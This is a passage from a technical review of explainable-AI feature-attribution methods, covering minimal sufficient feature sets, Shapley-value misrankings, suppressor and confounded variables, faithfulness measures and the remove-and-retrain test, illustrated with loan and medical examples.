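3. Mask that subset and repeat the search on the remaining features, until they no longer support the decision.

For Ana, this gives two subsets with one feature each. With all other values average, an applicant with 5 months at the address would get 0.41 and one with debt of 30 per cent would get 0.45, and both would be refused. The exact method needed both features to rule out applicants with very low debt or very long residence. "Her debt was enough" is therefore true if the alternative is an average applicant, but not if it can be any applicant.

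The subsets the search finds cannot overlap, so for the model (x₁ or x₂) and x₃ it would find only one of the two minimal sets. It also returns nothing when the average input already leads to the same decision, as with Carla, whose loan the bank approved.

### How hard the sets are to find

Checking that a set is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. With 30 yes-or-no features, 10 of them fixed, there are more than a million inputs to rule out. Given a way to check sufficiency, a simple way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and go through them in turn, removing each one if those left are still sufficient. The result can depend on the order. At (1, 1, 1) in the first model, trying x₃ first leads to {x₁, x₂}, while trying x₁ and x₂ first leads to {x₃}. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder.

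Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), for features with two values:

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Fewest features that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Multilayer neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

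A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows manageably with the size of the model. No such algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They believe the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer requires ruling out counterexamples. A short reason for a decision tree's output can be hard to find, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

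Finding a small set of features is still hard when the set only has to preserve the output with high probability. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for Boolean circuits, deciding whether some set of at most k features preserves the output with a given probability is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains Σ₂ᵖ. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set even reasonably close to the smallest size. Fixing another feature at its present value can also make the output less likely to stay the same, which cannot happen when the set already guarantees the output.

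These results describe worst cases, and small networks can be easy in practice. Labbaf and colleagues needed an average of 0.08 seconds per patient to find a minimal sufficient set for their network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons. They also computed logical formulas that relate several features to one another, and tried to shorten them until nothing more could be removed. Shortening the formulas took between 3 and 17 seconds per patient. It exceeded a two-hour limit for 50 cases on both a network with 15 inputs and three small hidden layers and a 784-input network that recognises handwritten digits. Because these failures involved formulas, they are only indirect evidence about the difficulty of finding minimal sufficient sets, but even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards.

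### Confident classifications from meaningless pixels

Searches that use masks can handle larger networks because they only need to run the model. Brandon Carter, Siddhartha Jain, Jonas Mueller and David Gifford used them to study image classifiers in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021). Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, still gave confident answers with 95 per cent of the image masked, leaving about 50 of 1,024 pixels, in which people could make out nothing meaningful. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, pixels near the border could be enough for a confident answer. The researchers named this overinterpretation, meaning that a network assigns high confidence to a class based on pixels in which people see no evidence for it.

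Such a subset may accurately explain why the network answered "dog", even though it tells a person nothing about why the photograph shows a dog. If it does, rejecting it because it looks senseless would hide a fault in the network, though it is difficult to show that the fault is real.

The network did not train on images that were mostly blank, so its confidence may come from the mask. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. To address this, Carter and his co-authors trained new networks on the reduced images alone, and these achieved high accuracy on reduced test images. They concluded that the pixels contain genuine statistical patterns of the benchmark. Their evidence is good but not conclusive, because the original network had received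 the whole image when the search chose the pixels. The pixels' positions could therefore reveal that network's answer, a problem that also affects L2X.

The subset also doesn't show that the network ignores the dog when the whole photograph is visible. In the three-feature model, {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} are both sufficient, but finding one doesn't show whether the other is. Masking the odd pixels and leaving the dog in place would test more directly whether the network needs those pixels.

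Combining several networks, or hiding random parts of the input during training, reduced overinterpretation. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the networks rather than in the search. Requiring every explanation to make sense to people would therefore be a mistake, at least when the reader is an engineer looking for faults.

### When irrelevant features get the highest scores

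Minimal sets are also a standard for judging attribution scores. By this standard, a feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Using minimal contrastive sets instead would classify each feature the same way, by duality. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one, and can give a relevant feature a score of zero.

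One of the decision trees in *Explainability is NOT a Game* outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ is enough to keep the output at 0, whatever x₁ is. Changing any one of those three changes the output. With all inputs equally likely, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, so x₁ has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is irrelevant to this output.

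The score for x₁ is partly defensible because its sign is correct. Learning that x₁ is 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so x₁ does push the output towards 1, although the other features outweigh it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x₁ plays no role in either keeping the output at 0 or changing it. A reader who knows that the scores describe average outputs need not be misled, but a lender that sorted features by absolute score would put x₁ first among its reasons.

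Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at each of the 16 possible inputs. The last column follows from their counts.

| Problem | Functions with the problem at some input | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
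| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of cases better indicates how often a single explanation would mislead, and it is much lower for the more serious problems. The models that people train are also not a representative sample of all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings exist for every number of features from four up, but it does not prove that training tends to produce them.

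A smaller example is harder to explain away. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a family of models with two features, one of which gives these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone fixes the output at 1. With all inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.5. Learning x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.5. Learning x₂ first raises it to 1.5, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.5. This gain and loss cancel, so x₁ scores 0, while x₂ scores 0.5. Using a zero baseline does not correct the ranking, because x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 2.

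The same researchers, Létoffé and colleagues, had already argued in 2024 that the problem lies in the value function v rather than in Shapley's rule, because v averages outputs from parts of the input space that have little to do with the output in question. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise, so that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the four-feature tree, x₁ scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each.

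The corrected scores can no longer show how far a feature moves the output or in which direction, so someone who wants to know why an estimate is above average still needs the older value function. They can also be harder to compute. For some logical circuits, a polynomial-time algorithm calculates the usual Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard.

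They also tried a correction that needs less computation, which runs the ordinary SHAP program on a function that records only whether the output stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The correction cannot help with the four-feature tree because that tree already has only two outputs, so the change only reverses the sign of every score.

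Marques-Silva and colleagues made the full correction practical in a program, nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation. Since the two programs measure different things, the lack of correlation doesn't by itself show which ranking is better.

The sample also weakens the guarantee. If a bank used its own records as the sample and no two applicants had the same income, only Ana's record would match her income, so income alone would count as sufficient for her refusal. Treating similar incomes as equal reduces this problem, but the bank must then decide how similar they have to be.

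## Features the model uses that are unrelated to what it predicts

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead a reader about the world. One reason is that the best model for a task may depend on a feature that is not associated with the target.

Imagine a clock that runs slow by a number of minutes that changes from day to day. A model has to work out the true time, Y, from the clock's reading, X₁, and the delay, X₂. The delay is unrelated to the time of day, and the reading is

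X₁ = Y − X₂

The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ is therefore always right. Both features have a weight of 1, although the delay alone carries no information about the time. A feature like the delay is called a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, without the clock, as one of two minimal examples.

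The effect of changing the delay depends on whether the reading changes with it:

| Situation | Reading | Delay (minutes) | Output | True time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 11:55 | 5 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Someone mistypes the delay | 11:55 | 6 | 12:01 | 12:00 |
| Someone sets the clock back a minute | 11:54 | 6 | 12:00 | 12:00 |

The true time is the same in every row. Methods that alter one input at a time measure the effect of the typing error. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ would not affect the output, but this is true only if X₁ changes in response, as it does when someone sets the clock back. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal removal for causal reasoning, assuming that one can change each feature independently. That assumption fails when the delay really changes, because X₁ changes with it.

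### How a suppressor gets the larger weight

A model can usually remove only some of the noise. In the other minimal example, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, the target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One feature carries the target plus noise, and the other carries only noise:

X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ have a mean of 0, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. Both are independent of Y. Their covariance is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5, or 0.506.

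Because the two noises tend to rise and fall together, subtracting some multiple k of X₂ from X₁ cancels part of the noise. What remains is H₁ − kH₂, with variance

0.8 − 2k(0.506) + 0.5k²

This is smallest when k = 0.506/0.5, or about 1.01, which reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. The model predicts 1 when x₁ − 1.01x₂ is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so we can scale them until their squares add up to 1:

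f(x) = 0.703x₁ − 0.711x₂

Although X₂ has no association with the target, its weight is slightly larger than that of X₁. A guess from X₂ alone is right half the time, from X₁ alone 87 per cent of the time, and from both 97 per cent of the time.

The order of the weights depends partly on the units, as it did for Ana's debt and time at address. X₂ varies less than X₁, so it needs a larger weight to have the same influence. If we rescale both features to have the same standard deviation, X₁ gets the larger weight, whatever the noise variances and correlation in this example. But the weight of X₂ is still more than half that of X₁, so the suppressor looks important in any units.

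*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the output might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

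### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming, Budding and their co-authors propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Haufe and colleagues state this as a test for attribution methods, called the statistical association property. A method has the property if

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y

where eⱼ is the score of feature j. With real data, the condition applies only to scores that differ significantly from zero. The implication runs in one direction, so a method may also give zero to a feature that is associated with the target. A method that always returned zero would pass, which is why the property can only be a minimum requirement.

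Most popular methods fail even this requirement. According to Haufe and colleagues, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proved that gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then studied a wider range of methods on the noisy example. The table shows the results of some of these methods for the model above at the input (0.5, −0.5), where the output is 0.71.

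| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value, marginal removal | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature | 47 points | 16 points |
| Covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

Conditional removal gives X₂ a score because the Shapley value averages over both orders in which the two features can be added. Adding X₂ first leaves the expected output at 0, but adding it after X₁ changes the output because X₂ helps to show how much of X₁ is noise. Shuffling X₂ lowers the accuracy from 97 to 81 per cent, which is worse than leaving the feature out, because the model still subtracts a quantity that no longer matches the noise in X₁.

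LIME also gives X₂ a score, because it approximates the model's weights. The nearest input that would change the prediction differs from the original by about 0.5 in each feature, so an explanation based on that input would change the suppressor as much as the informative feature.

Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that give the suppressor X₂ a score of exactly zero, all of which account for how the features vary together in the data. The proofs cover only a linear model with two features, and real suppressors are rarely independent of the target. Wilming and colleagues accept that if X₂ carried a small part of the signal, its correct score would be unclear.

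### The Pattern method

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, known as the Pattern method. The weights specify how to extract an estimate of the target from the features. The Pattern method reverses this by asking how strongly the extracted estimate appears in each feature, and it scores feature j by

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For X₂ this is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero. The method is a simple measure of association with the output, like the correlation in "How features are scored". It works here because the model has subtracted exactly the right amount of noise to make its output unrelated to X₂.

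The method therefore depends on how well the model removes the noise. Suppose a poorly trained model uses only X₁, so that f(x) = x₁. The covariance between X₂ and the output is then 0.506, so the Pattern method gives a positive score to X₂, which is unrelated to the target and which the model does not use. Haufe and colleagues claim the statistical association property for Pattern methods only under certain conditions, and this example shows why those conditions matter.

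Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a local linear model g around one input, as LIME does. It then takes real records, gives more weight to those close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the output of g. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the estimates stable, the score is

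aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, g(x)) / Var(g(x))

with both quantities weighted by closeness. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of g instead of the target because using the target would explain the task rather than the model.

The researchers tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which small block shapes on a noisy background determine the class. In one version, neighbouring pixels have similar noise, so a network can use background pixels to remove noise from the pixels in the shapes. Because the images were artificial, the researchers knew which pixels determined the class and could measure how far each method's heatmap was from the correct one. PatternLocal was clearly better than the other attribution methods on two harder tasks, one based on exclusive-or and one with shapes that moved and rotated.

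For moving shapes with correlated noise, however, two simple edge-detection filters did as well as PatternLocal or better, although they don't use the model at all. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp edges. The artificial lesions in their brain-scan examples have less clear outlines, and there the filters failed and PatternLocal's heatmaps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

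The researchers also tuned every method's settings using the correct answers for a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital that doesn't know which pixels matter couldn't tune the method this way. PatternLocal also needs enough training records near the input, and images that line up with one another, as brain scans do.

### Whether a score for a suppressor is a mistake

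A non-zero score for X₂ is correct if the explanation is meant to describe what the model does. In the noisy example, deleting X₂ and retraining the model would reduce accuracy by 10 points, and a sensor that began to return random values for X₂ would reduce it by 16. An engineer who saw a non-zero score would know that both were risks. Similarly, if a nurse records a patient's sex incorrectly, the diagnosis may change, and a score of zero for sex would hide the reason.

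In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither goal is right in general. Their loan example favours staying true to the model. They trained a linear model on Lending Club records and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley values. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages and recorded how far the estimated risk of default fell. The risk fell much faster when they computed the Shapley values with marginal removal than with conditional removal, which also credits features that the model doesn't use. Dominik Janzing and colleagues reject conditional removal because it credits these unused features.

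The loan result was almost certain in advance because, in a linear model, the Shapley value with marginal removal is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The experiment still shows what an applicant who wants a different output loses if her explanation follows correlations in the data.

A second experiment favours staying true to the data. Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate each patient's response to a drug, adding up the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, to predict the response. Ranking genes with conditional removal recovered more of the 40, because it shared credit with genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want that. Staying true to the data in this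 sense doesn't remove suppressors, though, since conditional removal still gave X₂ a score of 0.17.

Haufe and colleagues reply that people rarely want to know only what the model does. People want to diagnose faults, make discoveries or choose interventions, and they need facts about the data to do so.

Suppose an employer's test underrates women by five points. A model that adds five points for women corrects this. An auditor who finds the model's weight on sex might demand its removal, which would bring back the bias. At another company, a weight of the same size might come from records of past discrimination. The weight correctly describes both models, but the auditor cannot tell from it whether either model is unfair.

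Changing a feature that a model uses may not change the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, a medical condition may cause a symptom that a model uses for diagnosis. Relieving the symptom changes the model's output but may do nothing for the condition.

The reply is convincing for anyone who draws conclusions about the target. But Haufe and colleagues go too far when they treat the statistical association property as necessary for every purpose they discuss. One of these is finding changes that would alter a model's output, and changing a suppressor can do that. Another is helping a developer find which features a model uses so that she can delete the others. If she relied on a method with the property, she would delete X₂, even though the model uses it.

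### Features that matter only together

A method with the property can also miss features that matter only in combination. When the target is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, the method must give both flips a score of zero because neither is associated with the target on its own, even though together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues describe one promise of explainable AI as identifying unknown genetic factors that contribute to a disease through a complex interaction, but some of those factors might have no association with the disease individually.

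Wilming and colleagues leave interactions between features to future work. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) states that scoring features one at a time is not enough, and that a more complete method has to consider them together. Its printed example, the product of two features that are each 0 or 1, doesn't illustrate the problem, because each feature is associated with the product. The example works if the values are −1 and 1, which makes the product a form of exclusive-or.

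PatternLocal violates a strict reading of the property in one of its own tests. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent signals. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. PatternLocal gives the suppressor x₃ a score of zero and generally gives x₁ and x₂ non-zero scores. This result is sensible, but a strict reading would require x₁ and x₂ to score zero too, because neither is associated with the target when considered alone.

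Testing features in groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because a suppressor and half of an exclusive-or pair can look exactly alike. Consider two cases with yes-or-no variables:

- Two switches, X₁ and X₂, control a lamp, Y, which is on when the switches are in different positions.
- A sender encrypts a one-bit message, Y, by reversing it whenever a secret key, X₂, is 1. X₁ is the encrypted message.

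If the switches, the message and the key are all set at random, both cases produce the same records. The same four combinations occur equally often, and Y is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. The best model is also the same, so any score that depends only on the records and the model will be the same for the second switch and the key. But the switch is a cause, since flipping it changes the lamp. Changing the key, which is a suppressor, changes the encrypted text but not the message.

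### Suppressors and confounders

A feature can be misleading even when it is strongly associated with the target. In a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because doctors gave patients with asthma extra care.

Suppose 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma died, compared with 5 per cent of those with asthma, but 20 per cent of the asthma patients would have died with ordinary care. Asthma is then associated with survival in the records, so a method with the statistical association property may give it a large score. That score describes the model and the records correctly, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of it would endanger them.

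People often call this confounding by treatment, though strictly the extra care is a step between asthma and survival. A confounder causes both the feature and the target, as job security does at Ana's bank.

Whether a surprising feature is a suppressor or a confounded feature affects what to do about it. A suppressor has no association with the target but improves predictions as long as the noise stays the same, so removing it usually makes the model worse. A confounded feature predicts the target only while its connection with the hidden cause lasts. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods don't show which of the two a feature is.

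Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which the true causes were known. They generated records for 20,000 hospital patients, trained an XGBoost model to diagnose kidney disease, and explained it with SHAP. The model performed well, but three of its four features gave a false impression of the causes:

| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result | Reason for the difference |
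|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Strongest predictor, raises estimated risk | Diabetes leads to both, and the model has no data on diabetes |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers estimated risk | All the patients are in hospital |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through high blood pressure | Weakest predictor | Blood pressure already carries most of the information |

The result for age arises because both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so a younger patient there is more likely to have kidney disease. Age is a useful predictor in that hospital, but the same score would be wrong for the general population. Stopping insulin to lower the estimated risk could seriously harm a patient.

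### Why attributions do not answer causal questions

Carriero and colleagues conclude that attributions describe patterns in the training data and don't explain why a disease occurs. They add that a simpler model wouldn't solve this, because the assumptions needed to treat a coefficient as a causal effect usually hold for one variable at most. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about learning from models. They argue that methods which test a model on realistic data can reveal how the target depends statistically on the features, but they agree that these methods reveal only associations unless researchers add further assumptions.

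Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the strongest claim, that a true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation. Karimi defines a causal model as the variables, the equations by which some determine others, and the probabilities of the outside influences. He considers six questions, ranging from what generated the data to why a decision would have been different, and proves that any model that differs from the true one must answer at least one of them incorrectly.

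The proof of necessity depends heavily on its premises. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model would give and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one question, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. He describes it as an ideal, comparable to the best possible classifier, and accepts that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

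His distinction between the causal structure of the trained model and that of the world is more useful in practice. An engineer can run the bank's model with any debt figure and see the effect on the output, but she cannot rerun Ana's life with a longer stay at her address to see whether Ana repays.

Martin and Haufe show how adding causal knowledge changes a score. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

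G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 133. If one ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is above 99 per cent. If the other ate 100, it is below 1 per cent, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, although one breakfast doesn't protect anyone.

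The cc-Shapley method requires a diagram of which variables cause which. When it scores a feature, it treats the values of the other features as set from outside rather than observed. If the doctor could set the glucose level directly, it would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so learning about the breakfast would give the doctor no information about diabetes, and breakfast would score zero.

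The scores depend on the diagram, which the user has to supply. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows this for a related method that scores effects on a model's output. In a linear model with two correlated features, the scores match those from marginal removal if a confounder produced the correlation, and those from conditional removal if each feature influences the other. For the lamp and the encrypted message, cc-Shapley gives X₁ a score of magnitude 0.25 in both cases. It gives the second switch the same score and the key zero, but only because the user's diagrams already distinguish the two cases.

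## Testing whether the chosen features reflect the model

Even someone who only wants to know about the model, not the world, needs a way to check whether an explanation is correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is easy to check for the formula at Ana's bank. For a network with millions of weights, nobody has a list of the features that mattered, so researchers usually compare the explanation with what the model does when its input changes.

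### Three common measures

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicted. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats attribution scores as forecasts. It subtracts a random amount Iᵢ from each feature and compares the forecast drop in the score with the actual one:

infidelity = E[(Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

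where φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i. Lower is better. The weights of a linear model have an infidelity of zero because they forecast every change exactly.

Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for a selected subset R, originally a set of words in a text:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the subset is nearly enough by itself to produce the output. A high comprehensiveness score means that the output depends heavily on the subset.

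The score for refusing Ana is 1 − f(x), or 0.70, and resetting a feature to the average counts as removing it. The score is 0.69 if the bank keeps only her time at address and her debt, and 0.46 if it removes only those two. The two-item list therefore has a sufficiency of 0.01 and a comprehensiveness of 0.24, the drops from 0.70. A list with address and income would do worse on both, at 0.10 and 0.15. These measures test only one replacement for each missing feature, so a good (low) sufficiency score is much weaker than the guarantee a sufficient set provides.

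Many other measures are variations on these. One removes image regions in order of their rank and averages the drop in the score, and another adds noise to the highest-ranked features. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight such measures and sorted them by what they test: whether attribution scores match changes in the output, whether disturbing the chosen features changes the output, or whether those features are enough to preserve it.

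### The same explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues also proved that any two of the three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features. All four are present, and the score is 20. Removing x₁ alone lowers the score by 12, while removing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the scores are:

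| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 6 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 5 |

We can compare three explanations using three measures. Infidelity uses all four attribution scores and removes one feature at a time, while the other two measures use only the top two features.

| Explanation (scores for x₁ to x₄) | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
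|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. A has perfect infidelity because it gives the exact drop in score from removing each of the four features alone, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1. Keeping only B's top two gives the highest score. C has the best comprehensiveness because x₃ and x₄ can largely replace each other, so removing either one lowers the score only a little, but removing both lowers it by 19.

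Shanklin and colleagues built this model for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often the measures disagree about trained models. They do cite experimental evidence of disagreement from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for heatmaps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness measures disagree mostly because they measure different things, not because some of them are faulty. Similarly, two people can disagree about which of two cities is hotter because one compares summer peaks and the other compares yearly averages. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Neither the list itself nor the requirement that an explanation be accurate settles which meaning is intended.

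They conclude that anyone who chooses a measure must justify it by how the explanation will be used, including the rules that apply and the purpose it serves. Someone looking for errors in her own loan record has reason to care about what happens when a feature changes. A doctor who asks whether the marked part of a scan is enough to support a diagnosis has reason to care about sufficiency. This is sensible, but it lets a developer pick the measure on which her own method does best and justify it afterwards. She could avoid suspicion of this by publishing the measure and her reasons for choosing it before running the test.

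All eight measures compare outputs, so none of them can test a claim about the model's internal computation. The two programs that the bank's programmers could have written, one with a formula and one with a table of stored results, would get the same result on every measure.

### Inputs the model has never met

A model's output may depend on how a feature is removed as well as on its absence. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", and a grey patch over the dog's head lowers it to 0.3. The drop may be due to the loss of the head, but it may also be due to the patch, since none of the training photographs had one. If a patch of the same size on the grass lowered the probability to 0.4, most of the original drop would be due to the patch.

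Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top half, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

One test removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, then trains a new network on the altered images. Training on images with the same kind of gaps makes it less likely that accuracy falls just because the gaps are unusual. A larger fall in accuracy is evidence that the method chose informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

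But ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that needed explaining. In "How features are scored", the model g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ ignored x₃, which was always a copy of x₂ in the data. An explanation that gives x₂ credit and x₃ none describes g correctly. But a model retrained without x₂ can use x₃ with no loss of accuracy, so x₂ would appear unimportant under ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the target remains in the data. This is useful to know before deleting a feature, but it doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to g.

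The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the pixels that make up a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole. The retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, so accuracy stays high and the method scores poorly even though it located the dog correctly.

Another solution is to train the original model with features missing. Guide Labs, an AI company, did this with a language model called Steerling-8B. During training, a mask replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that removing words by masking them therefore doesn't take the model outside its training data. They report that its average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of open models of similar size that used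 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is the company's own account of its model, and the approach can't help someone test a model that is already trained.

### Choosing features that give away the answer

In methods such as L2X, the network that selects the features can learn to encode the answer in which features it selects, even if the values of those features are unrelated to the answer. Neil Jethani and colleagues described this problem in 2021.

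The exclusive-or of two coin flips is enough to show it. The selector may show only one flip, and it shows x₁ whenever the output is 1 and x₂ whenever the output is 0:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Selected feature | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x₂ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x₂ | 1 |

The second network can always predict the output by checking which flip it received. The explanation therefore scores perfectly on sufficiency with one feature, although neither flip alone reveals anything about the output. A user who reads "x₁ = 0" as the reason for an output of 1 has learned nothing about how the model works.

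Running the original model would partly expose the trick, because with the hidden flip set to 0, its output would match in only two of the four cases. As another check, Jethani and colleagues suggested training the second network on randomly selected features, so that the choice of feature carries no information during training. In this example, the second network could then do no better than guess.

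In 2024, Aahlad Puli and colleagues defined a selection as encoding the output if knowing which features were selected improves the prediction beyond what their values provide. Here, knowing that one of the flips is 0 leaves the output at even odds, but also knowing that the selected flip is x₁ determines the output. Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR and the check with random selections can each fail to rank explanations without encoding above those with it.

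The selector in this example learns the trick because training rewards it. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and Sarpong and Commey report that doing so can leave a model's predictions almost unchanged.

### Why an exact score can be no better than a guess

An explanation with no encoding and exact scores may still fail to answer a user's question. The second bank's model penalises only applicants who have both less than 12 months at their address and debt above 25 per cent. With the average applicant as the baseline, Ana's Shapley value is −0.12 for each of these features, yet one more month at her address wouldn't change the model's output for her.

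Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline: Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

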